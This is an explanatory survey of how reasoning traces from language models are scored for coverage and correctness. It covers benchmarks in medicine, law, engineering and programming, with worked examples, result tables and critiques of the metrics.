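The Reasoning Evaluator, Qiu and colleagues' scoring system for MedR-Bench, separates repetition, factual error and omission. GPT-4o makes the judgements in three stages.

**Sorting the model's steps.** GPT-4o puts each step of the trace into one of four classes:

- A **citation** only restates information from the patient's record.
- A **repetition** only restates a conclusion from an earlier step.
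- A **redundancy** is irrelevant and adds nothing meaningful to the decision.
- **Reasoning** adds an insight that contributes to the decision.

Only steps in the last class count as effective. Let $e_i$ be 1 if step $i$ is effective and 0 otherwise.

To check the facts in each effective step, GPT-4o writes search terms and sends them to a search engine such as Google or Bing. GPT-4o then summarises the top three pages and checks whether the step agrees with them. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the step is effective and passes this check, and 0 otherwise.

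GPT-4o checks whether each step of the case report's reasoning appears anywhere in the model's trace. Let $f_j$ be 1 if it finds expert step $j$ and 0 otherwise.

For a trace with $N$ steps and a reference with $M$ steps, the three scores are

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \qquad \text{factuality} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j$$

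Completeness is the same as step coverage. Qiu and colleagues compare factuality to precision, but a step counts as factual if it agrees with the web pages, even if the case report doesn't contain it. Efficiency measures only whether a step adds something, so a false step can still count as effective. *M3CoTBench* defines efficiency differently, as the number of correct steps per unit of time.

The web search lets GPT-4o check claims against more than its own memory, but three highly ranked pages may be wrong or may not address the exact claim. The fact check also skips citations. If a model misquotes a laboratory result and GPT-4o classifies the sentence as a citation, the mistake lowers efficiency but not factuality.

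### A worked example

Take an invented case. A 60-year-old woman is tired and has lost weight. She takes ibuprofen every day. Her blood tests show low haemoglobin, small red cells and low ferritin, a protein that stores iron. An expert writes five steps:

1. The blood tests show anaemia from a lack of iron.
2. After the menopause, slow bleeding in the gut is a likely cause.
3. Daily ibuprofen may have caused a bleeding ulcer.
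4. The weight loss raises the possibility of bowel cancer.
5. She therefore needs camera examinations of both the stomach and the bowel.

The model's trace splits into eight units:

| Unit | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her low haemoglobin means that she is anaemic. | Matches expert step 1 |
| 2 | Small red cells and low ferritin point to a lack of iron. | Matches expert step 1 |
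| 3 | After the menopause, the likely cause is bleeding in the gut. | Matches expert step 2 |
| 4 | So this is anaemia from a lack of iron. | Repetition |
| 5 | Ibuprofen may have given her a bleeding ulcer. | Matches expert step 3 |
| 6 | Coeliac disease can also cause a lack of iron. | Valid, but not in the reference |
| 7 | Her normal blood pressure rules out bleeding from the bowel. | Error |
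| 8 | An ulcer from the ibuprofen is therefore possible. | Repetition |

Unit 7 is an error because slow bleeding often leaves blood pressure normal. Four units match, but the first two share an expert step, so the trace covers three of the five. The scores are:

- **Coverage** (or completeness) is 3/5, or 0.60.
- **Precision** is 4/8, or 0.50, since four of the eight units match.
- **F1** is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55.
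- **Efficiency** is 6/8, or 0.75, because every unit except the two repetitions adds something.
- **Factuality** is 5/6, or about 0.83, because one of the six effective units is false.

These figures depend on rules that a paper may not spell out. Units 4 and 8 restate expert steps 1 and 3, and the calculation doesn't count them as matches. Counting them would raise precision to 6/8 and reward the model for repeating itself. Identifying a repetition also requires a rule. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a language model compares steps in pairs and labels them as repetition if they express much the same idea, even in different words.

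The definition of precision makes a larger difference. Seven of the eight units are true, so if precision is defined as the share of steps that are correct, it is 0.88, and F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.71.

How the evaluator splits the trace into units also affects the scores. If the evaluator treated units 1 and 2 as one, precision would fall to 3/7 and efficiency to 5/7, even though the text would be the same. Only coverage would stay at 0.60.

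The error in unit 7 lowers the model's factuality score by one-sixth. It also prevents the reasoning that leads to expert steps 4 and 5, the possible cancer and the examinations that could find it. The formulas score the false statement and the two omissions as if they were unrelated.

### Scoring without an expert reference

Expert steps are expensive, so some researchers ask a judge to estimate how many steps a question requires, then divide the number of steps found in the trace by that estimate. Zhou and colleagues used this method to score traces without a reference, and nearly all models received similar, high scores. One likely reason is that the judge sees the trace when it estimates how many steps are required. If the trace leaves out a consideration, the judge may leave it out too, so it is missing from both counts and doesn't lower the score. The judge also returns only these two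 counts, so a doctor who sees the score has no list of steps to check.

Another approach is to count how much of the information in the problem the model used. It suits abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits a set of observations, as in diagnosis or detective work. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, use this measure, which they call evidence coverage, to train models. A judge lists every specific detail in the problem, including minor ones, and marks whether the trace explicitly connects it to the chosen explanation. If the judge lists $m$ details and $z_j$ is 1 when the trace accounts for detail $j$ and 0 otherwise, then

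$$\text{evidence coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j$$

One of their examples compares a model's responses to the same question at three points in training. The model's trace accounted for none of the three details at first, then two, and finally all three. The model chose the correct answer each time, so a score based only on the answer would not have shown the change.

Evidence coverage made up a third of the reward during training, and the rest depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning ran from evidence to explanation. For one model, average evidence coverage on new tasks rose from 33.1% to 52.9%, compared with 39.1% after training on correctness alone. A rise is unsurprising because training rewarded coverage directly. Adding evidence coverage to the correctness reward raised average accuracy by only about half a percentage point on the two models tested.

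The denominator in CEDAR-GRPO is the length of the list the judge returns. The program doesn't remove duplicates, so a detail that appears twice counts twice. The judge also sees the trace while making the list, so two traces for the same problem may be scored against different lists. AbductionBench separates listing the observations from matching them to the trace. One prompt asks for the observations in the question without showing the trace. A second prompt supplies that list, says not to change it, and asks where the trace first uses each observation. Across three models, traces with correct answers used 72% of the observations on average, compared with 61% for traces with incorrect answers.

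The two methods also differ on what counts as using an observation. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "the patient's temperature is 38.4°C" and never mentions the temperature again. AbductionBench counts the observation as used because the trace restates it. CEDAR-GRPO gives no credit because the sentence does not connect the temperature to an explanation. The Reasoning Evaluator classifies the same sentence as a citation and lowers the efficiency score.

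Neither method measures how much of an expert's reasoning the trace contains. The pneumonia question lists ten values from the blood count, but the experts' steps mention only two of them, since most of the others have no bearing on the choice of bacterium. The experts' own reasoning would therefore score poorly on evidence coverage. A trace could also account for all ten values and still omit the experts' third step, that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in such patients. That fact comes from medical knowledge, not from the question, so checking the trace against the question's observations cannot reveal that the step is missing.

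## What have coverage tests found in medicine?

In the three main medical coverage tests of 2025, models left out between a tenth and two-thirds of the clinicians' reasoning. The one test that also checked facts found that most of what the models wrote was true. Those models are now old, and tests from 2026 use newer ones. The 2026 tests found the largest gaps late in the reasoning, when a model has to interpret a finding or decide what to do about it.

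### Which reasons the models missed

In May 2025, Wu and colleagues scored the traces of six models on 897 cases from MedCaseReasoning. They then fine-tuned three small models (trained them further on specialised examples) and scored those again.

| Model | Clinicians' reasons covered | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0% | – |
| m1-7b-23k | 49.5% | – |
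| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% | 48.6% |

OpenAI's o3 diagnosed more cases correctly than any of these models, but it has no coverage score because OpenAI does not release o3's full reasoning.

Each model attempted every case ten times. If any attempts gave the right diagnosis, the team scored the trace from one of them, chosen at random. The scores therefore overrepresent each model's better work. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 32% of cases correctly in a single attempt and 48% at least once in ten attempts.

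The missing reasons were often diagnoses that the model had not considered, or findings that rule out a common disease. One patient had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that can look like the tick-borne infection Rocky Mountain spotted fever. The doctors ruled out the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened when the fever spiked. The small medical model m1-7b-23k diagnosed the infection without mentioning these features of the rash in its trace.

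Earlier training on medical reasoning did not necessarily improve coverage. MedReason-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on machine-generated medical reasoning, covered fewer of the clinicians' reasons than the original Llama.

### Training on clinicians' reasons

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 13,092 cases that were not in the test set. The reference reasons are numbered lists, so each model first rewrote them as continuous prose without adding information. Having each model prepare its own training text kept out knowledge from stronger models.

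Relative to its starting value, coverage rose by 50% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 28% for MedReason-8B and about 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 29%. Llama's gain is small enough that the 95% confidence intervals before and after overlap. The share of cases that the models diagnosed correctly at least once in ten attempts rose by 41% on average. The paper's abstract swaps these two averages.

The case of the transplant patient with Wilson disease and psychosis is an example of what fine-tuning changed. Its three reference reasons each rule out a rival diagnosis. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B covered only one of them, that there was no build-up of copper, and diagnosed psychosis caused by the transplant. Afterwards, it considered and rejected a series of alternatives, covered all three reasons and correctly diagnosed schizophrenia.

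The new trace gets a perfect score even though some of its reasoning is unsound. It dismisses organ rejection from missed doses of tacrolimus because the drug level was low, but missed doses would cause a low level. This mistake doesn't lower the score because organ rejection isn't in the reference. The trace also gets credit for excluding tacrolimus as the cause of the psychosis, although it cites only the low level and the doctors argued from timing.

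Some of the gain in coverage may come from learning how case reports are written. The training and test references came from the same process, and both consist largely of exclusions, so a model that learns to list and reject alternatives will match more of them. But the fine-tuned models also diagnosed more of 302 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases from outside the data set. For example, the share that Qwen-2.5-7B diagnosed within ten attempts rose from 12% to 25%. Style alone can't explain that improvement, but Wu and colleagues did not measure coverage on those cases.

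### True statements, missing steps

MedR-Bench scores step coverage, which it calls completeness, separately from factuality. Qiu and colleagues tested five models on its 957 diagnosis cases in March 2025. In one version, the model received all the patient's test results. In another, it received none at first and could ask for tests once. GPT-4o played the patient and supplied any of those results that the case report contained.

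| Model | Factuality, all results | Completeness, all results | Factuality, requested results | Completeness, requested results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.9% | 75.4% | 83.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98.2% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0% | 78.3% | 87.2% | 54.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.0% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 66.9% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 96.8% | 75.1% | 88.6% | 53.4% |

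With all the results, four of the five models had factuality near 95% or higher, while completeness was between 75% and 83%. Scores on rare diseases were about the same. *Reasoning4Sciences* calls completeness a persistent bottleneck in medical reasoning, but its figures match these so closely that it probably adds little independent evidence.

When the models had to request tests, completeness fell by 13 to 29 percentage points. The models requested only about 38% to 44% of the tests in the case reports, and a model could not include the doctors' reasoning from, for example, a biopsy it never requested. The lower completeness scores therefore reflect poor choice of tests as well as gaps in reasoning. Factuality also fell by 8 to 12 points for every model except QwQ, whose score rose. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to invent reasoning when results are missing.

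The 496 treatment cases show a similar gap, with factuality at 94% to 97% and completeness at 68% to 78%, even though the models had the full record and the diagnosis. Only 21% to 31% of the treatment plans were judged correct, so a model could give much of the doctors' rationale and still recommend a different treatment.

Some of the steps missing from DeepSeek-R1's answers appeared in its separate thinking text. The table gives scores for the reasoning that models wrote in their answers. When DeepSeek-R1 had all the results, its thinking text covered 90.8% of the doctors' steps, compared with 78.3% for its answer. The difference was also 12 to 13 points when it had to request tests and when it planned treatment. A doctor who sees only the answer still misses those steps. To include them, the model would have to write down more of what it had already considered, rather than learn more medicine.

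### The same model on three tests

The results from MedThink-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues published in July 2025, are lower than those from MedR-Bench. Medical experts scored twelve models on its 500 questions, and coverage ranged from 45.3% for Med42-70B to 75.9% for MedGemma-27B. The LLM judge's scores for these two models were within three points of the experts'. Both are medical models, so specialised training doesn't guarantee good coverage. Size doesn't guarantee it either, since MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored above DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

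DeepSeek-R1's coverage in the three tests was 64.2% on MedCaseReasoning, 72.7% on MedThink-Bench, and 78.3% or 90.8% on MedR-Bench, depending on which of its text is counted. The gap between 64.2% and 90.8% is striking because both figures come from comparing R1's thinking text with references from published case reports.

Wu and colleagues' references consist largely of reasons to exclude rival diagnoses, while Qiu and colleagues' references summarise the doctors' discussion more generally. The two teams also used different judges. It isn't possible to separate the effects of these differences using the published scores, but the scores do rule out any simple claim that R1 covers a particular share of clinical reasoning.

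### Coverage in newer models

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a newer result on MedCaseReasoning in *MedGuideX*, using a model they trained on the logic of clinical guidelines. They turned recommendations from American guidelines into 2,793 small programs, each of which takes facts about a patient and returns an action. They used these programs to generate practice questions with written reasoning. Some questions changed one fact about the patient so that the correct action changed too.

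The resulting model, MedGuideX-9B, covered 62.8% of the clinicians' reasons, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. But GPT-5 diagnosed more cases correctly (55% against 41%). Its coverage score probably understates how much its reasoning covered, because OpenAI does not release the model's full reasoning and a judge can score only the written rationale.

Two physicians also compared the two models' rationales on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX for completeness in 36 of 40 judgements and GPT-5 in three. The models were almost level on conciseness. The selection of cases favoured MedGuideX, so its real advantage is smaller than these figures, but the comparison shows that equally correct answers can come with very different amounts of reasoning.

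Wu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1's 64.2% from selected attempts, and it describes coverage in the model's thinking. GPT-5's 50.8% therefore does not mean that coverage has declined since R1.

### From findings to recommendations

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of where newer models lose points. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,536 items written by physicians. Every criterion that contains a medical claim links to the supporting passage in a guideline or other source, so a reader can check why a model gained or lost a point.

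In 365 of the items, the model receives a real laboratory report with a little background and no statement of the clinical problem. The criteria for these items follow the stages of a doctor's reasoning:

| Stage | Mean score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant findings | 77.0% | 58.3–88.0% |
| Calculate an index or clinical score | 39.2% | 19.1–62.4% |
| State the rule that applies and name its source | 16.5% | 9.0–34.4% |
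| Apply the rule to the patient | 36.6% | 20.7–70.2% |
| Recommend next steps | 16.0% | 8.2–24.6% |
| Avoid listed safety errors | 95.5% | 92.6–98.2% |

The models usually noticed the abnormal results. They were much less likely to calculate a useful index from them, and they seldom gave the recommendations the physicians had specified. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason, because every model correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. Those questions named the guideline and listed the right answer among the options, whereas with the laboratory reports the models had to recognise which guideline was relevant.

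The 16.5% score for stating a rule exaggerates the problem. The prompts asked models to interpret the case but not to cite references, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not naming a source. All ten models did better at applying rules than at stating them. The materials were in Chinese and relied mainly on Chinese guidelines, so an answer based on equivalent international advice may also have lost points. The low score for recommendations is harder to dismiss, although prompts that asked for next steps might have raised it. Zhao and colleagues did not test physicians on the same items, so we don't know how much a doctor would leave out when answering the same prompts.

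### Reasoning as the information arrives

Most of these tests present a case all at once. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead divides 1,238 questions from American medical licensing exams into stages, such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. For each stage, clinicians wrote or revised a list of the disorders they would suspect by that point. The model must produce the same list from the same information, and F1 measures how closely the two lists match.

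Models that did well on the original exam questions still had considerable room for improvement on the staged version, and general-purpose models did worse than specialised reasoning models. Fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on the clinicians' lists raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.11. Most of this gain came from precision, as the models mainly learned to stop suggesting disorders that the clinicians did not suspect. A test of coverage alone would not have measured this improvement.

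In the main test, the model also saw the clinicians' conclusions from earlier stages. When the fine-tuned models had to build on their own earlier conclusions, mistakes carried over to later stages.

*BrainTRACE* (2026) found a more severe version of this problem in reasoning about brain scans. It divides each of 70 cases into steps that a model passes or fails. The strongest models passed roughly 30% to 43% of the earlier steps, but on the final step, which brings the evidence together, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed only 7.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini had the highest overall pass rate, 24.5%, but neither it nor Claude Opus 4.6 passed every step of any case. Increasing GPT-5.4's reasoning effort changed which kinds of steps it passed but didn't raise its overall pass rate.

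### Do models reason alike about similar cases?

Expert doctors are thought to organise their knowledge into diagnostic schemas, reusable patterns that link a type of illness to its typical findings and to the features that distinguish it from similar illnesses. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) looked for signs of these schemas in 750 reasoning traces. The traces came from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which each worked through 50 difficult published cases under three prompts.

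GPT-5.4 converted each trace into a graph. The nodes are items such as findings and possible diagnoses, and the links show relations such as a finding supporting or counting against a diagnosis. If a model used stable schemas, its graphs should be more alike for similar cases than for unrelated ones. But average similarity was almost the same for similar cases (0.475) and unrelated cases (0.472). For comparison, converting the same trace twice gave a similarity of 0.825.

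This is weak evidence that the models lack schemas. The score mostly reflects the general shape of the graphs, and the part that measures clinical content was inconsistent when Patel repeated the conversion. Patel also grouped cases largely by organ system, but two lung diseases can require quite different reasoning. No doctors worked through the same cases, so we don't know how consistent an expert would be.

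The study has no expert reference, so it does not measure coverage, but one result is relevant to the omissions that Wu and colleagues found. About 76% of the graphs contained at least one link in which a finding distinguishes between diagnoses. Newer models therefore often write the kind of reasoning that was commonly missing in 2025, though the graphs do not show whether the models choose the same distinctions as a clinician. Prompting the models to challenge each diagnosis and then defend or revise it increased this kind of reasoning by a third.

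### Is omission still the main weakness?

In the tests that score both omissions and false statements, models still lose more through omissions. That was true of MedR-Bench in 2025 and of the laboratory reports in 2026. Part of the difference comes from how these tests count errors. Zhao and colleagues deduct points only for errors on a prepared list, so a model can make an unlisted mistake without penalty, whereas every missing criterion lowers its score.

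Per-step scores also make errors look rare. If 95% of steps are true and errors are independent, a ten-step trace has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false step. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two physicians rated 12 traces from a system in which copies of a small model act as specialists and debate a case. The physicians found factual errors in 37.5% of their ratings and incomplete reasoning in about 21%. Twelve traces are too few for precise percentages, but errors may be as serious a problem as omissions, at least for small models.

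A model can also include the crucial step and then fail to use it. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had physicians annotate 200 traces from 40 rare cases, with varying amounts of the patient's information hidden. They report a 68.6% mismatch between reasoning and output, in which the correct diagnosis appears in the trace but not in the final answer. A coverage score would still count the correct diagnosis as covered in such a trace.

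## What have they found in law, engineering and programming?

A court judgment records both the points in dispute and the court's decision on each, so researchers can score separately whether a model raises an issue and whether it reaches the right conclusion. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used Korean judgments to build LEGIT, a data set for scoring both. Tests in engineering, programming and science look for other kinds of step, such as an intermediate quantity in a calculation or a requirement that a program has to meet.

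### Court judgments as trees of issues

In LEGIT, a model receives the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claim, and predicts the court's order. The 24,406 cases are civil and administrative, and Lee and colleagues kept only those in which the law dictates the outcome. They excluded claims for damages, for example, because judges have discretion over the amount. They set aside 300 cases for testing.

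Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each judgment into a description of the facts and a tree of issues. The root of the tree contains the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order. Each issue below it contains a party's argument and the court's conclusion on it, and can branch into narrower issues. The median case has seven issues. The researchers inspected the 300 test cases and corrected errors by hand.

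In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue for a payout after a death. The company has to pay only if the death resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external, so each condition is an issue. Whether the cause was external depends on narrower facts, such as whether the person choked or had a medical condition that could explain the death.

An LLM judge checks whether the trace raises each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. Let $f$ be 1 if the model predicts the final order correctly and 0 otherwise. For each of the $N$ issues below the root, let $c_i$ be 1 if the trace raises issue $i$, and let $d_i$ be 1 if it also decides the issue as the court did. Then

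$$\text{LEGIT score} = 5f + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i + \frac{3}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

The maximum is 10, with 5 points for the final order, 2 for issue coverage and 3 for issue correctness.

In an invented case, a tenant sues for the return of a deposit, and the court orders the landlord to repay all of it. The case has five issues, so each is worth 0.4 points for coverage and 0.6 for correctness.

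| Issue | Court's conclusion | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lease has ended | Yes | Right | Right |
| 1.1. The tenant gave notice in time | Yes | Right | Not raised |
| 1.2. The parties later renewed the lease | No | Not raised | Not raised |
| 2. The landlord may keep some of the deposit for unpaid rent | No | Wrong | Right |
| 2.1. The tenant missed the last month's rent | No | Wrong | Not raised |
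| Final order | Repay in full | Wrong | Right |

Trace A covers four issues and is correct on two, so it scores 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.8. Trace B covers only half as many issues but scores more than twice as much, 5 + 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 7.0, because it is correct on both issues and on the final order.

Lee and colleagues tested twelve models from OpenAI, Google and LG. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of 10. These models are now old, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do. Half of the points depend on the final order alone, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 covered 57% of the issues. All three parts of the score fell as the number of issues in a case rose.

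The separate parts can distinguish traces that end in the same mistake. In another case, a company in debt had paid off one creditor at the expense of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE-3.5-32B both predicted the wrong order because they concluded that the favoured creditor should pay the plaintiff directly. But Gemini identified all three legal conditions for cancelling such a deal, while EXAONE mentioned only one.

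### Missing an issue or deciding it wrongly

Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In a decomposition error, the model misses the narrower issues on which a larger one depends. In a deduction error, it finds an issue but decides it wrongly. Both occurred in the insurance case. The small model EXAONE-3.5-7.8B never listed the three conditions for an insured accident, and its analysis turned to irrelevant matters. OpenAI's o3 got further, but it wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked to death.

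To see how these errors affect the parent issue, the researchers looked at parent issues that the models had raised. Models decided these correctly much less often when the trace raised none of the narrower issues, or when it decided at least one of them wrongly, than when it correctly decided all the narrower issues it raised.

In a more detailed breakdown, wrong decisions on the narrower issues were associated with a larger drop in accuracy on the parent issue than omissions were. Accuracy on the parent issue rose at least as much when coverage of the narrower issues went from almost none to about a third as when it went from a third to nearly all. These are correlations, and a difficult case could cause errors at both levels without one leading to the other.

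Models tended to miss issues deep in the tree, and coverage fell rapidly with depth. But when a model did raise a deep issue, it was more likely to decide it correctly than an issue near the root. This may be partly because deep issues are often narrow questions of fact, whereas an issue near the root depends on everything below it.

Some omissions are not failures of legal reasoning, because the tree contains the arguments that the parties made, and the model has to anticipate them from the facts. In a sample of 306 issues from the training cases, about 5% were claims with no basis in the facts, which the court had rejected for lack of evidence. A good lawyer who knew only the facts might never think of such a claim. LEGIT also gives no credit for sound arguments that neither party raised.

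### Retrieval raised coverage and training lowered it

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of improving Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. The first was retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. For each case, it added ten passages from statutes and Supreme Court decisions. Retrieval raised the total score by about 0.4 points, with gains in the final order, issue coverage and issue correctness.

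With a method that looks for shared words, the search program found only about 4% of the sources that the courts had cited. The researchers suggest that seeing any legal text may prompt a model to reason more like a lawyer. The content of the text could also help, because a statute lists the conditions that a court has to consider, and a model that sees them is more likely to address them. When the researchers supplied the sources that the courts had cited, scores rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points across the three models they tested.

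The second method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. With the LEGIT score as the reward, Gemma-3-4B improved from 4.02 to 4.77, nearly matching a version almost seven times its size. It predicted more final orders correctly and decided more issues correctly, but it raised fewer issues.

Lee and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage to the greater harm that wrong decisions do to the parent issue. A model that raises a doubtful issue may decide it wrongly and undermine the conclusions that depend on it, so training favours models that stick to straightforward issues.

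This explanation holds only if the final order has a large effect on the score, because the score deducts nothing for a wrong decision on an issue. Trace A in the tenant's case earns 0.4 points for raising the missed rent, although it decides that issue wrongly. If leaving out the missed rent had led the model to decide issue 2 correctly and order full repayment, it would have lost 0.4 points for coverage but gained 0.6 for issue 2 and 5 for the order, raising its score from 2.8 to 8.0. A model can therefore still learn to cover less when its reward includes coverage.

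Rewarding the reasoning nonetheless worked better than rewarding the answer. The model trained with only the final order as the reward reached 4.31 and predicted fewer orders correctly than the model trained on the full score. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so another run could give somewhat different results.

### Calculated quantities in engineering

In engineering, a step can be a number that a computer program checks directly. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 150 templates in chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that chooses realistic values, writes a question, and calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity. Three experts in the relevant branch had to approve each template. Milestones are the intermediate and final quantities that the question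 doesn't state, and milestone coverage is the share of them that a model's written solution reaches.

One template asks how fast a mass vibrates on two springs. Suppose that the mass is 5 kg and that the springs, joined end to end, have stiffnesses of 6,000 and 3,000 newtons per metre. Then

$$k = \frac{6000 \times 3000}{6000 + 3000} = 2000 \text{ N/m} \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{2000}{5}} = 20 \text{ rad/s}$$

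The milestones are the combined stiffness $k$ and the natural frequency $\omega$. A program counts a milestone as reached if its value appears anywhere in the solution to within 0.5%, allowing for a change of units. If the program can't find the value, an LLM judge decides whether the solution reached it in another form, didn't need it, or missed it. The solution gets credit only in the first case. The judge decides 11% to 24% of the milestones, depending on the model.

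Because the program checks only for numbers, a solution can match a milestone by accident. To measure how often this happens, Gull and colleagues compared each solution with the milestones of a sibling problem, which uses the same template with different values. If the sibling has a mass of 17.5 kg and two springs of 14,000 newtons per metre, its milestones are 7,000 and 20. The solution to the first problem contains 20 but not 7,000, so its coverage of the sibling's milestones would be 1/2. The average of these accidental scores is the chance floor, and real coverage is meaningful only if it exceeds this level.

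The revised study tests eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 15 questions from each template. The models' final-answer accuracy ranged from 81% to 99%, with half credit for partly correct answers, and their milestone coverage ranged from 81% to 92%. The five most accurate models scored so closely that most differences between them could be due to chance.

Wrong answers often contained much of the right derivation. For the four models with the lowest accuracy, wrong answers contained between 46% and 59% of the milestones, while the chance floor was at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of these models' wrong answers contained every milestone. This is possible partly because the final-answer test is stricter, and on 17 templates it requires the exact digits the question asks for.

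Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models found that most errors were slips in calculation. Only 28% of their judgements identified a more basic problem, such as a wrong formula, a wrong set-up or an invented fact, and such problems were rarer on easy questions. In the legal cases, by contrast, models often missed the narrower issues. Engineering exam questions usually specify exactly what to calculate, so the model has less to find for itself.

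Giving models the relevant equations had an effect similar to that of legal retrieval. All three models that received them stated 3 to 7 percentage points more of the milestones in the expected derivation. But only the weakest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gave clearly more correct answers, up from 81% to 88%.

### Flawed steps behind correct engineering answers

Milestone coverage can miss errors, so Gull and colleagues added two checks on individual steps. The first is a program that redoes each calculation a model writes out. If a model writes that 0.92979 to the power 2/3 is 0.95300, the program flags the step because the result should be 0.95263. It flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. A model that writes out more arithmetic gives the program more to check, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model calculates less carefully.

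Experts reached a decision on 189 of these flags and confirmed 171, or about 90%, as real slips. The second check, in which an LLM judge looks for errors in the remaining steps, was much less reliable. In a separate set of solutions that experts had labelled step by step, only seven of the 15 flags it raised inside correct answers marked real errors. Together, the two checks found just 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had identified in correct answers.

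A misstated rule is particularly hard to detect when the numbers are right. For example, the hydraulic radius of a channel is the area of the flowing water divided by the length of the channel's wetted edge. The researchers took a correct solution and reversed the formula in words but left the calculation 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 unchanged, so the arithmetic was correct and every milestone still matched. They planted 60 such errors in different solutions. The programs caught none of them, and the best of four LLM judges caught 22.

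A good solution can also get a coverage score that is too low. One problem is to find the vorticity of a fluid, a measure of its local rotation, at a point where $x = 1.3$. The reference solution calculates two rates of change at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. A model instead simplified the general formula to $3x$ and got 3.9 in one step. Its answer and method were correct, but its coverage was 1/3.

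Such shortcuts account for many of the missing milestones in the best models' work. Excluding the milestones that the judge considered unnecessary raises coverage from 92% to 98% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 90% to 98% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These adjusted figures are probably somewhat too high, because the judge is lenient. In a test with 88 values that solutions did not contain, it labelled a quarter of them unnecessary.

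### Requirements in programming

For programming, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, compared each trace with the task description instead of an expert's solution. They gave six reasoning models 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of practical problems in the programming language Python, and told the models to set out their reasoning in numbered steps. Twenty-one graduate students then rated the 600 traces, with three students for each task. They listed the requirements in the task description and checked which of them the trace addressed:

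$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{requirements addressed}}{\text{total requirements}}$$

In one example, the program has to generate a random string of a certain length, use only the permitted letters, measure its similarity to another string, and return the results in a particular format. The trace covers everything except the format, so its completeness is 3/4. (The study prints 4/5, although it lists only four requirements.)

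Completeness problems were the most common kind of flaw and affected 44.5% of the traces. Problems with efficiency, such as repetition, affected 33.5%, and problems with logic only 7.5%. Yet average completeness was above 90% for five of the six models:

| Model | Completeness | Hard tasks solved | Other tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 99.4% | 28.6% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.9% | 14.3% | 37.2% |
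| o3-mini | 97.7% | 35.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| QwQ | 90.3% | 28.6% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.0% | 14.3% | 27.9% |

The high scores and the high problem counts probably measure different things. The most common problem, found in about 32% of traces, was failing to handle edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty file or a missing value. Task descriptions often don't mention these, so a trace can cover every stated requirement and still have a completeness problem. In one task, the program had to calculate the correlation between students' scores and grades. The trace included every step of the calculation but not what to do if a score was not a number.

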